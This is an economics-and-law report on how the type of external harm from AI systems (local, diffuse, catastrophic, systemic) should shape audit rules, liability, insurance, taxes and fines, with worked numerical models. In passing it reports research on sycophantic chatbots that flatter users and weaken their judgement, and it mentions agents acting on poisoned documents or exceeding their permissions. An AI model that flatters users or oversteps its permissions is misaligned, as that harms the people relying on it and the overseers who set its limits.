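# How the type of external harm from AI systems shapes audit regulation

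## What is an external harm, and what can an audit do about it?

An external harm is a harm that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that the decision-maker does not bear. Economists call this a negative externality. Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920, used factory smoke as an example. Suppose a police force buys face-recognition software, the software matches a camera image to the wrong man, and officers detain him overnight. The vendor earns its fee and the police get a tool that usually helps them, but the man had no part in the purchase and never agreed to it. Unless a court or a regulator steps in, the people who decide how accurate the software must be don't have to take his detention into account. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that companies that build policing tools naturally put the needs of their police users first,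 though the community under surveillance may want something different.

Audits are one way to make those responsible take external harms into account, along with lawsuits, insurance and taxes. In an audit, someone other than the team responsible for a firm or an AI system checks it against a standard. How much an audit can achieve depends largely on the type of harm. A person who is wrongfully arrested can complain, but when the news becomes slightly less reliable, most of the millions of people harmed will not notice.

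### Strangers, customers and people who misjudge

Buyers keep some harms in check without any regulator. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains that consumers who believe a product is risky avoid it or pay less for it, which gives the seller a financial reason to make it safer. An accounting firm that catches its AI assistant inventing figures cancels the subscription, and the developer loses revenue. This mechanism fails when the victims are not customers. Polinsky and Shavell's examples are fishermen after an oil spill and homeowners near an exploding chemical factory, who cannot punish the company by buying less. The detained man cannot do so either.

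A harder case is the user who bears the harm personally but does not foresee it. Allcott and Sunstein use the term internalities for harms that people impose on themselves by acting against their own best interest. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students with an unrestricted chatbot copied its answers, some of them wrong, onto their practice sheets and were then unprepared to solve similar problems alone. Students whose version of the tool made them attempt the problems kept their ability to learn. The first group also misjudged how much it had learned, which makes the harm an internality, because students who had known about it might have stopped using the chatbot.

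Flattery may work the same way. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with a third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise reports that users clearly prefer validation, which can worsen their judgement. If so, the market rewards flattery even when it harms users. The size of the harm is uncertain, because in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) a measurably flattering model still made people's choices less polarised on average, and more accurate where a right answer existed. Making the model more flattering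 weakened the depolarising effect, but at current levels this did not outweigh the useful information the model gave.

The distinction between internalities and external harms matters because the case for intervening is so different. In an exchange summarised in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Point/Counterpoint* (2015), Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley object that rules made for consumers' own good rest on a supposed deficiency in consumers rather than a market failure. That objection can be disputed, but it hardly applies to external harm, since the detained man made no choice for a regulator to second-guess. The incentive to take care also differs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that people who are hurt in their own accidents always have some reason to be careful, because insurance does not take away the pain. A firm whose accidents hurt only others lacks that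 reason.

One product can cause both kinds of harm. In the 2025 experiments on flattery, users also showed weaker prosocial intentions, which suggests that part of the harm falls on relatives and colleagues who never used the product.

### Six questions and four types

External harms differ in ways that decide what an enforcer can see and do. Six questions bring out most of the difference.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) coded 9,001 AI incidents by whether the harm fell on an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature. For 1,901 of them, it also checked the risk warnings that the responsible companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of what the paper calls social system harms, such as damage to the information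 ecosystem or to democratic processes. The paper argues that harm to everyone leaves no particular victim who can hold the company to account, so it never becomes a financial risk worth mentioning to investors. The comparison measures what companies tell investors, not how carefully they behave. AI models did most of the coding, but they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents, and the gap is so large that coding errors probably don't explain it.

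Whether victims try to recover their losses depends partly on how many people share the harm. If five million people lose two dollars each, the total loss is ten million dollars, but few of them would spend a day recovering two dollars. A single business that lost the same ten million would probably sue quickly.

External harms differ in how probable and how large they are. A certain loss of one million dollars a year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing a billion dollars have the same expected cost, but they pose different problems for a regulator. Someone who watches the second activity for ten years has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and if the billion-dollar loss does happen, the firm may not have enough money to cover it.

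An external harm is harder for an investigator to trace to one system when it involves AI agents, which are programs that act through other software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes failures that start in one layer of a system and surface in another, as when an agent acts on a poisoned document. Whoever wrote the document, the model's developer and the firm that ran the agent can then each blame the others.

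External harms differ in how reversible they are. Money can replace lost wages, but it cannot make leaked medical records private again. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) contrasts the burden of AI's electricity demand, which rises and falls with use, with the unrestricted release of a powerful model that lacks safeguards, which nobody can take back.

The external harm from one firm's system can depend on what other firms do. Let D(A) be the harm when only firm A runs its system, D(B) the harm when only firm B does, and D(A,B) the harm when both do. If D(A,B) is larger than D(A) + D(B), the two firms together cause extra harm that neither causes alone. An auditor who examines only A measures D(A) at best, and D(A) may be zero.

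The answers fall into four recurring patterns.

| | Local harm | Diffuse harm | Catastrophic harm | Systemic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | Identifiable people or businesses | The public, in tiny shares | The public, perhaps future generations | Often people with no link to any one firm |
| How many | Few | Thousands to millions | Possibly everyone | Varies |
| Probability and size | Common enough to observe; moderate | Near certain; tiny each, large in total | Rare; more than the firm could pay | Rises as more firms act alike |
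| Traceable to one system | Yes | Seldom, for any one victim | Sometimes, after the event | No |
| Reversible | Often, with money | In part | Sometimes never | Slowly, if at all |
| Depends on other firms | No | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

Local harm, such as the wrongful face match, affects a limited set of identifiable people, and an investigator can trace it to one system. Diffuse harm consists of losses that are too small for any one victim to notice or pursue, but large when added up. Faivre and Cen give the example of misinformation. Generating plausible falsehoods costs almost nothing, but readers, platforms and public institutions spend time and money checking them.

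Catastrophic harm is rare, too large for the responsible firm to pay for, and sometimes irreversible. It would occur, for example, if an attacker used a highly capable model to help build a biological weapon. Its probability is speculative, as Faivre and Cen acknowledge, and there is no track record from which to estimate it.

Systemic harm arises from several systems or firms together, and nobody can see it by examining only one of them. The clearest example in Faivre and Cen is employment. They do not count it as an external harm when one firm replaces some of its workers with software, and an inspector at that firm would find an ordinary business decision. But it may become an external harm when firms across many industries do this at once. The same skills then lose value in several occupations, the displaced workers have nowhere to move, and payroll-tax revenue falls just as more people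 need public support.

One system can cause several of the types of harm in the table. Allmendinger and colleagues report that changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%. The outlets' lost revenue is a local harm, with identifiable victims and an obvious source. The harm to readers, who are left with a weaker press, is diffuse. A general-purpose model can cause a wider range of harms, such as screening out a qualified job applicant, adding to online falsehoods and helping an attacker.

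Some harms don't fit neatly into one type. The utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of data-centre demand. The victims are easy to list, which suggests local harm, but the sum is small for each household, and it is hard to separate AI from other computing in the same buildings. Part of the harm comes from a transfer of risk. Utilities build capacity for forecast demand, and if the data centres use less, regulators may let the utility recover the cost from all customers. Ohio responded with a tariff that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to twelve years, which puts some of the cost back on the party that causes it.

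European law uses "systemic risk" more broadly than this report uses "systemic harm". Under Recital 110 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, general-purpose models "could pose systemic risks" (quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025), so the term covers a disaster that one model causes alone. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, is broader still. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, list the four categories of systemic risk that the largest platforms must assess: the spread of illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on democratic processes, and effects on matters such as public health or gender-based violence. Illegal content that injures only one person could fall under the first category.

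### What auditors examine, and who they are

An audit produces a finding, which moves no cost back to the firm unless someone acts on it. When customers bear the harm, publishing the finding may be enough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect developers that pass rigorous audits to win business from cautious buyers. People outside the sale have no purchases to withhold, so a finding about external harm usually has to reach a regulator, a court or the public. Publicity alone has sometimes worked. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to disclose safety records in their financial filings, and that AI providers narrowed gaps in their error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public.

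Auditors can examine three things. They can review a company's procedures, including who approves a release, how the firm protects its models from theft, and whether staff follow the written safety policy. Brundage and colleagues favour this company-wide view because harm can come from a model that the developer uses only internally, which tests of the public product would miss. Auditors can also test the model itself by feeding it inputs and scoring the outputs. Finally, they can measure effects on people after release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it collects reports of adverse drug reactions and inspects products that attract repeated complaints.

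A test can be sound in what it measures and still miss harm to the people a system misidentifies. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face-recognition vendors without measuring differences between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues recount that it therefore overlooked error rates up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men, until an outside audit called Gender Shades pushed it to address them.

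Audits conventionally fall into three types, depending on who performs them. In a first-party audit, a separate team within a company examines the company's own products. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that the supplier has kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, the examiner is ostensibly independent and may be a private firm or a public body such as a nursing-home inspectorate. Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a first-party audit when the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" only for outside examination with deep access to non-public information, which excludes most academic and journalistic testing of public products.

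### The choices in an audit rule

Any law or contract that requires audits has to settle seven matters. The rest of this report is about how the right answer to each changes with the type of harm. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen existing audit schemes in the United States, from organic food to financial statements, and the schemes differ on nearly every point compared.

1. Whom to audit. Five of the thirteen schemes cover every firm in their scope. Most of the others select by risk, by complaint or, for telecommunications equipment already on sale, at random.

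2. When. An auditor can come before the harm occurs (ex ante), for example before a model's release, or after it has occurred (ex post), when a complaint or an accident has shown where to look.

3. How often. The audit rate is the probability that a given firm or system is audited in a given period. AI makes this choice awkward because the object keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues think that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose periodic reviews of slow-moving things such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of the rest.

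4. With what access. Access largely determines the detection rate, the probability that an audit finds unsafe conduct that is there. An auditor with only the public product sees less than one who can read training records and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four assurance levels on roughly this basis, and they judge the top two, at the highest of which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, not yet feasible.

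5. Against what standard. "Is there bias?" is hard to audit. Raji and colleagues suggest questions anchored in existing law, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act. A demanding standard has a danger of its own, overregulation, which means enforcing precautions that cost society more than the harm they prevent.

6. With what penalty. A bad finding can lead to a fine, a ban, an order to fix the fault, publication or nothing. Only four of the thirteen schemes require the auditor's results to reach the public in some form.

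7. Who selects and pays the auditor. In nine of the thirteen the audited party does both. In the other four, among them nursing-home inspections and clinical-trial audits, a regulator does. Whether the auditor's pay should also depend on what the audit finds is a separate problem, and a difficult one when the people at risk are not in the room.

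## When does a harm call for audits rather than lawsuits, insurance or taxes?

An audit costs money even if the system turns out to be harmless. The firm pays the auditor, its engineers spend time answering questions, and the release may be delayed. A lawsuit costs nothing until harm occurs, and a firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes already has a financial reason to take sensible precautions. Anyone who proposes mandatory audits should therefore explain why this incentive is too weak.

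The usual framework for this question comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which compares liability after a harm occurs with safety rules set beforehand. The choice depends on whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Audits belong with the safety rules, which have little force if nobody checks whether firms follow them. Shavell concludes that societies have mostly chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. AI causes harms of both kinds, so these considerations have to be applied to each type of harm separately.

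### Applying Shavell's four considerations

A firm usually knows better than a regulator what a precaution costs and how well it works. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains why this favours strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The court only has to measure the harm, and the firm weighs that cost against the cost of preventing it. A regulator who prescribes the precaution has to know both the cost of the harm and the cost of preventing it. For the wrongful face match, the vendor is the best judge of whether better training images or a stricter matching threshold would prevent more errors for the money.

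This advantage disappears when victims can't see the harm. Shavell's example is an odourless carcinogen, which the state may detect before the people breathing it do. Diffuse harm from AI is similarly hard for victims to notice, and the developer has little reason to look for it. With systemic harm, a regulator with access to several firms could learn something that none of them knows. With catastrophic harm, the developer knows its model best, but the lack of a track record hampers both the developer and the regulator.

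A developer's ability to pay matters mostly when the harm is catastrophic, and the chance that it will be sued matters mostly when the harm is diffuse or systemic. A large developer could easily afford to compensate ten million people who each lost five dollars, but hardly any of them would sue. Someone who loses a job because a whole industry has automated has suffered a serious loss, but has no obvious defendant to sue.

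Courts spend money only when harm has occurred, which Shavell counts as a considerable advantage when harm is unlikely. Audits can still be worth their cost if the unlikely harm would be catastrophic. Suppose a yearly audit costs $1 million and prevents a disaster that would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Society then spends an average of $10 billion on audits for each disaster it avoids, which is a good bargain if the disaster would cost $500 billion. For diffuse harm, running costs clearly favour audits. Shavell notes that when pollution affects millions of people continuously, measuring the damage victim by victim probably costs more than the alternatives, even in class actions. One audit of an AI system can cover all its victims.

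### How much the firm expects to pay

In an illustrative example, a firm can skip a safety step. Skipping it causes $50 million of expected external harm in each of three cases, but the type of harm differs.

| | What happens if the firm skips the step | Expected harm | Why the firm pays less | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 500 people lose $100,000 each | $50m | Only 80% recover their loss | $40m |
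| Diffuse | 10 million people lose $5 each | $50m | Nobody sues | $0 |
| Catastrophic | A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $500bn loss | $50m | The firm is worth only $20bn | $2m |

If the step costs $30 million, taking it is worthwhile for society in all three cases, but only the firm facing $40 million in damages has a reason to do so. The other two would save $30 million by imposing $50 million of harm on others. Audits and fines have to make up the amounts missing from expected liability ($10 million, $50 million and $48 million). The next section gives the resulting audit rates.

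The result for local harm depends heavily on the assumption that 80% of victims recover their losses. A man the police detain overnight knows that something went wrong, but a job applicant rejected by a screening program may never learn that software made the decision. If only 20% of victims recovered their losses, expected liability would fall to $10 million, and the firm would skip the step. Local harm can therefore call for audits too, when the victims are identifiable in principle but don't know that they are victims.

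Some losses are also hard to express in money. Shavell notes that courts can price a wrecked car from the market, but no market exists for a lost family album. If damages cover only the financial loss, the firm has too little reason to be careful, so he suggests adding a fine that goes to the state. For death and serious injury, where compensation is always partial, *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* concludes that combining safety rules with negligence liability may work better than liability alone.

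### The judgment-proof problem

The $2 million in the catastrophic case reflects what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell (1986) models in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let x be the cost of the injurer's care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss if the accident happens. Society does best when the injurer minimises x + p(x)L. But a firm with assets y smaller than L cannot lose more than y, so if it is risk-neutral it minimises x + p(x)y instead. Under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and above some minimum level of assets, care rises with assets. In the example, the firm would have to be worth $300 billion before the threat of damages alone made a $30 million precaution worthwhile.

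A negligence rule does somewhat better than strict liability, because the firm pays only if its care fell below the standard the court requires. Suppose the safety step cuts the chance of disaster from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Under strict liability, taking the step reduces the firm's expected payment from $4 million to $2 million. Under negligence, it reduces the payment to zero, because the firm has met the standard. The incentive doubles but is still far below the step's $30 million cost.

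Judgment-proof firms may also take up activities that they should avoid. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the utility would bear only a small fraction of them. Safety rules don't fully solve this problem, because a firm that follows them still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. An auditor can confirm that an AI developer followed every required procedure without showing that the developer should have built the model.

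Other remedies make more assets available to cover liability. Courts can hold a parent company or another party with control over the firm liable for its accidents. If the $20 billion firm had a parent worth more than $500 billion, and courts could reach the parent's assets, expected liability would return to the full $50 million. A regulator can also require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell thinks this is a blunt tool. A chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars but have an expected cost of only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who could comfortably pay that expected cost.

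### Why lawsuits and audits can work together

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Liability is too weak on its own because some firms escape suits or cannot pay. The regulator knows too little about each firm to set the right standard for it, and a uniform standard demands too much of firms that could do little damage and too little of those that could do a lot. If the standard is modest, liability can lead the more dangerous firms to take more care than it requires, at least as long as they have assets to lose.

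Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen give a different reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a 1987 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990. Even if every victim sues and every firm can pay, a firm may not know how much care a court will later consider adequate. Suppose a level of care x costs C(x) and leaves an expected harm of A(x), and R(x) is the probability that a court will find that care inadequate. Society wants to minimise C(x) + A(x), but the firm minimises C(x) + R(x)A(x).

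Uncertainty about the court's standard of care can lead a firm to spend too little or too much on care. More care reduces the expected harm, but the firm gains from that reduction only in proportion to its chance of being held liable. More care also lowers that chance, and a firm that isn't found negligent pays no damages. Suppose that spending $25 million on care is best for society. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, and $10 million of expected harm remains. If the court is equally likely to set its standard anywhere between $5 million and $45 million, an extra dollar of care saves the firm only 75 cents, so it spends too little. If the range is $20 million to $30 million, the extra dollar saves $1.50, so the firm spends too much.

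A minimum safety standard helps in the first of these cases. Kolstad and colleagues assume that courts never require less than the regulator does, so a minimum removes the lowest standards from the range a court might apply. In the illustration, a minimum of $15 million leads the firm to spend the ideal $25 million. If the regulator set the minimum at $25 million, the firm would spend more, because it would still fear that a court might demand more. So when liability works, the regulator should set its standard below the level it wants to see. Where the courts are predictable and firms are already overcautious, a minimum standard makes things worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

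The original paper uses genetic engineering as its example of a technology with an uncertain legal standard and car accidents as its example of a settled one. AI is presumably closer to genetic engineering for now. The paper also suggests relying on regulation alone where lawsuits have no chance of success, as with new harms that people suspect of being catastrophic and losses too small for each victim to recognise. In those cases the regulatory standard should be set at the full ideal level, since liability adds nothing. However, the model leaves out errors in enforcing the standard, which is a large omission when the enforcers are auditors who may miss things.

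Kolstad and colleagues assume that a firm that passes an audit can still be sued, and note that American courts did not accept compliance with a regulation as a complete defence. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that mistakes by courts make litigation unpredictable, which can discourage useful innovation, so compliance with a safety standard should sometimes reduce the penalties and sometimes rule out liability altogether. In the example above, shielding the firm from lawsuits removes $40 million of deterrence for local harm but only $2 million for catastrophic harm. Protection in exchange for audits is therefore much easier to defend for catastrophic risk, provided that the audits are good.

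### Can insurers do the auditing?

An insurer can pay damages that a judgment-proof firm cannot, but the firms that need insurance most have the least reason to buy it. Shavell's 1986 paper describes someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of damage. For this person, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses they would never have borne. For the $20 billion firm facing a $500 billion loss, the share is 96%. A fair premium would cost the firm $50 million, while it expects to lose only $2 million without insurance.

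The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on whether insurers can observe a firm's precautions. Shavell's model predicts ideal care if they can and adjust the premium accordingly. If they cannot, it predicts that a fully insured firm takes no care, because its premium stays the same and the insurer pays for accidents. This is an extreme case of moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to be less careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) likewise concludes that insurance requirements improve incentives when insurers can observe care and weaken them when they cannot. Compulsory insurance therefore still requires audits, but makes them the responsibility of the insurer, which can lose money if it does them badly.

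*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) examines when insurance would reduce harm overall. It compares the damage from moral hazard with the benefit of what insurers do to prevent losses, such as monitoring customers, refusing cover to reckless ones and paying for safety research. The potential benefit is largest where other incentives are weakest, so the analysis finds the most promise in catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. It finds much less in accidents to customers and in small risks, where market pressure already supplements liability. For the most capable AI models, it recommends mandatory insurance for catastrophic risk only. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover the few major developers. The law would bar developers from using pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. The author works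 for a company that underwrites AI risk, although the company did not fund the research.

Liability insurance is a poor fit for diffuse harm. It covers what a firm might owe in court, so if nobody will sue over the harm, the insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to inspect the system. Harms that surface many years later pose a similar problem, because when a firm renews its policy every year, the current insurer has little reason to worry about claims that a later insurer might have to pay.

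Insurers are also far from ready for the catastrophic role. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents sits in ordinary cyber and liability policies whose prices don't reflect it, and that insurers have begun to write exclusions. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurers normally learn from past claims, but the length of the tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so claims data go out of date quickly. The report, whose lead author also wrote the 2025 analysis, recommends that insurers use test results and independent audits instead.

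According to the paper, insurance policies with limits in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but that is small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. In the example, adding $10 billion of cover to the firm's own $20 billion would raise the expected cost of skipping the step only from $2 million to $3 million. For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues want a dedicated mutual, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens), special liability rules and government support.

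Systemic harm is a problem for insurers too, because they rely on customers not having accidents all at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at the same time. They advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at a model supplier until they can estimate those losses better. That is prudent, but it means that insurers won't check for shared weaknesses for now.

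### Punitive damages before the disaster

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston who co-wrote that insurance report, has proposed a way to make liability work for catastrophic risk. A court cannot collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the firm or destroys the courts, so Weil wants to collect them earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that the firm can pay for, and the accident shows that the firm was also risking an uninsurable harm, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. American courts generally reserve punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss, for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

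The firm in the example would not pay for $48 million of the expected harm. Suppose skipping the safety step also creates a 10% chance of a minor accident that leads to a lawsuit. Punitive damages of $480 million would add $48 million to the firm's expected liability, and a firm worth $20 billion could pay them. Its expected liability would then be the full $50 million, so it would take the safety step.

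The proposal works only if the minor accidents are common enough. If skipping the step created only a 0.2% chance of a minor accident, the punitive damages would have to be $24 billion, which the firm couldn't pay. Some disasters may happen without any minor accidents beforehand. A model that would help a skilled attacker build a biological weapon might not cause any small accidents related to that ability, and then no plaintiff could bring the suit.

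The court also has to estimate the probability of a disaster that hasn't happened, and if firms cannot predict its estimate, they face a larger version of the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues describe. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. An award of $480 million for a $1 million accident far exceeds that ratio, so the proposal would probably need legislation, and even a statute might not survive a challenge. The proposal may work best for accidental harms that occur in both small and large versions, such as those caused by an agent that exceeds its permissions.

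### Which AI harms could a government tax?

A corrective tax charges a firm for the harm it is expected to cause, whether or not the harm occurs. This avoids the judgment-proof problem. Shavell's 2005 survey describes a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could not pay the $1 million, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, the expected harm. Similarly, the $20 billion AI firm could easily pay a $50 million tax for skipping the safety step. The tax also discourages firms from doing too much of a risky activity, which safety rules often fail to do.

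The tax is hard to set because the government has to know the expected harm. Courts have an easier task with local harm, because they can wait and measure the actual loss. For catastrophic harm, the tax is only as accurate as the estimated probability. If the chance of the $500 billion loss is 1 in 1,000, the right tax is $500 million, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the right tax is $5 million. Nobody can currently say which probability is closer for a given model. A later section considers what a tax can still do when the firm and the regulator disagree about the risk.

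AI's burden on electricity systems is probably the easiest harm to tax. Meters record how much power a data centre uses, and utilities know roughly what new capacity costs. Ohio already applies a similar idea by requiring minimum payments from data centres, though these are not a tax.

Job losses are harder to tax, even though layoffs are easy to count. Because the external harm comes from many firms' layoffs together, the tax rate would have to rise with total displacement. Shavell's survey notes that corrective taxes can vary with the quantity of pollution, so this is possible in principle. But officials would still have to separate layoffs caused by AI from those that would have happened anyway.

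Some taxes, such as a tax on the harm from misinformation, need audits to work. To set that tax, the government would need to know how often a model produces plausible falsehoods and how far they spread. A developer that reported its own error rate would pay less tax by understating it, so someone independent would have to test the model. The government could instead tax the amount of text that a model generates, which is easy to measure. But that tax would fall equally on a recipe and a fabricated quotation, so it would discourage use without rewarding accuracy.

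## How often should firms be audited, and how large should the fines be?

An audit makes up for missing liability only if a firm that skips a safety step expects the audit to cost it money. The expected cost depends on how often audits happen, how often they find the problem, and how much the firm then has to pay.

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in a 1968 article on crime, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). In his account, a person commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds what they could get by using their time and money in another way. He attributes criminals' choices to different costs and benefits rather than different basic motives. This may describe some criminals poorly, but it seems a fair first approximation of a company deciding whether a safety test is worth the delay.

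Let c be the money a firm saves by skipping a precaution, a the audit rate, d the detection rate, F the fine and L the firm's expected liability. The firm takes the precaution when

a × d × F + L > c

Suppose the precaution costs $30 million and nobody will sue. If a regulator has an 80% chance of auditing the firm each year, each audit has a 50% chance of finding that the precaution was skipped, and the fine is $100 million, the firm expects to pay 0.8 × 0.5 × $100 million = $40 million if it skips the precaution, so it takes it. If the chance of an audit were 50%, the firm would expect to pay only $25 million, so it would skip the precaution.

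If the regulator's budget fixes the audit rate, deterrence depends on the size of the fine. Under the standard rule, which Polinsky and Shavell (2005) trace back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, the fine equals the harm divided by the probability of catching the violator. When victims can also sue, the regulator should first subtract the expected liability from the harm. With an audit rate of 20% and a detection rate of 50%, a violator has a 10% chance of paying, so in the previous section's example the fine should be $100 million for local harm, $500 million for diffuse harm and $480 million for catastrophic harm. If collecting a fine costs the authority money, Polinsky and Shavell would add that cost to the fine. A firm that saves more than $50 million by skipping the precaution would still skip it, which is best for society because the precaution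 would cost more than the harm it prevents.

### The best audit rate

A regulator with a flexible budget also has to decide how many audits to buy. Suppose the amounts that firms in an industry would save by skipping the precaution are spread evenly from 0 to C, and the regulator doesn't know what any particular firm would save. Skipping the precaution causes expected external harm of H, and each audit costs k. Fines and damages only transfer money, so the costs to society are the harm, the precautions and the audits.

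Now suppose the regulator raises the audit rate by one percentage point. The expected fine rises by 0.01 × dF, and the share of firms that change their minds is 0.01 × dF/C. Each of these firms was close to indifferent, so its savings were about adF + L. When it takes the precaution, society avoids H and gives up those savings. The extra audits cost 0.01 × k per firm. The regulator should keep raising the rate until the gain equals the cost:

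(H − L − adF) × dF/C = k

Solving for a gives the best audit rate:

a = (H − L − kC/(dF)) / (dF)

This is a special case of the condition that Polinsky and Shavell derive for enforcement spending in general, with liability added.

H − L is the harm the firm does not already expect to pay for. kC/(dF) is an allowance for the cost of auditing. It is large when audits are expensive, when the expected fine from an audit is small, or when firms' savings vary so widely that a higher audit rate changes few decisions. Dividing by dF, the fine a violator expects from one audit, converts money into an audit rate. A negative result means audits aren't worth their cost, and a result above 100% means the regulator should audit every firm in every period.

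The table uses H = $50 million, C = $100 million, k = $5 million, d = 0.5 and F = $100 million. These values give an expected fine of $50 million per audit and an allowance of $10 million for audit costs. The liabilities come from the previous section.

| | Expected liability (L) | Harm the firm doesn't expect to pay for (H − L) | After the allowance | Best audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | $40m | $10m | $0 | 0% |
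| Diffuse | $0 | $50m | $40m | 80% |
| Catastrophic | $2m | $48m | $38m | 76% |

In all three cases, firms that would save less than $40 million by skipping the precaution take it. Those that would save between $40 million and $50 million skip it, even though society would be better off if they took it. To deter them in the diffuse case, the regulator would have to audit every firm, which would cost an extra $1 million per firm to avoid a net loss of only $0.5 million per firm. Polinsky and Shavell prove more generally that the best enforcement policy tolerates some violations, because deterring the last few would cost more than the net loss they cause society.

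The 0% audit rate for local harm depends on most victims recovering their losses. If only 20% did, expected liability would be $10 million and the best audit rate would rise to 60%.

### Should the regulator raise the fine and audit less?

Audits take skilled people's time, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing if firms are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. Becker concluded that a regulator could then lower the probability of punishment, raise the punishment in proportion, and get the same deterrence for less money. The next table applies this to the diffuse case and also varies the detection rate.

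| Fine | Detection rate | Best audit rate | Share of firms that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| $200m | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| $1,000m | 50% | 10% | 49% |
| $100m | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| $100m | 10% | 0% | 0% |

With a tenfold fine, the regulator can do about one-eighth as many audits and still get more firms to comply. Ideally, half the firms would skip the step, because skipping saves them more than the $50 million of harm. The lower rows show that when an audit finds only a quarter of skipped steps, the regulator should audit every firm, and three-quarters of firms still skip the step. If an audit finds only 10% of them, auditing isn't worth its cost unless the fine is much larger.

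False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a firm that might be fined anyway gains less by complying. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, deterrence depends on the detection rate minus the probability of wrongly fining a compliant firm. If audits in the diffuse case wrongly found a violation 10% of the time, the best audit rate would rise from 80% to about 94%. To avoid a mistaken finding, firms may also take more care than the rule requires.

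Becker's argument implies that the fine should be everything the violator owns, but Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons for smaller fines. One audit usually covers several violations. An inspector who checks whether a developer has safeguards against weapons misuse can check its record-keeping on the same visit, so if the regulator needs a high audit rate for the serious violation, it can deter the minor one with a modest fine. Fines for minor violations also have to be low enough that firms still have a reason to avoid serious ones. If missing a filing deadline cost a developer the whole company, it would have nothing more to lose by hiding dangerous test results. Very large penalties may make juries reluctant to convict and give violators a reason to spend more on concealment, which lowers the detection rate.

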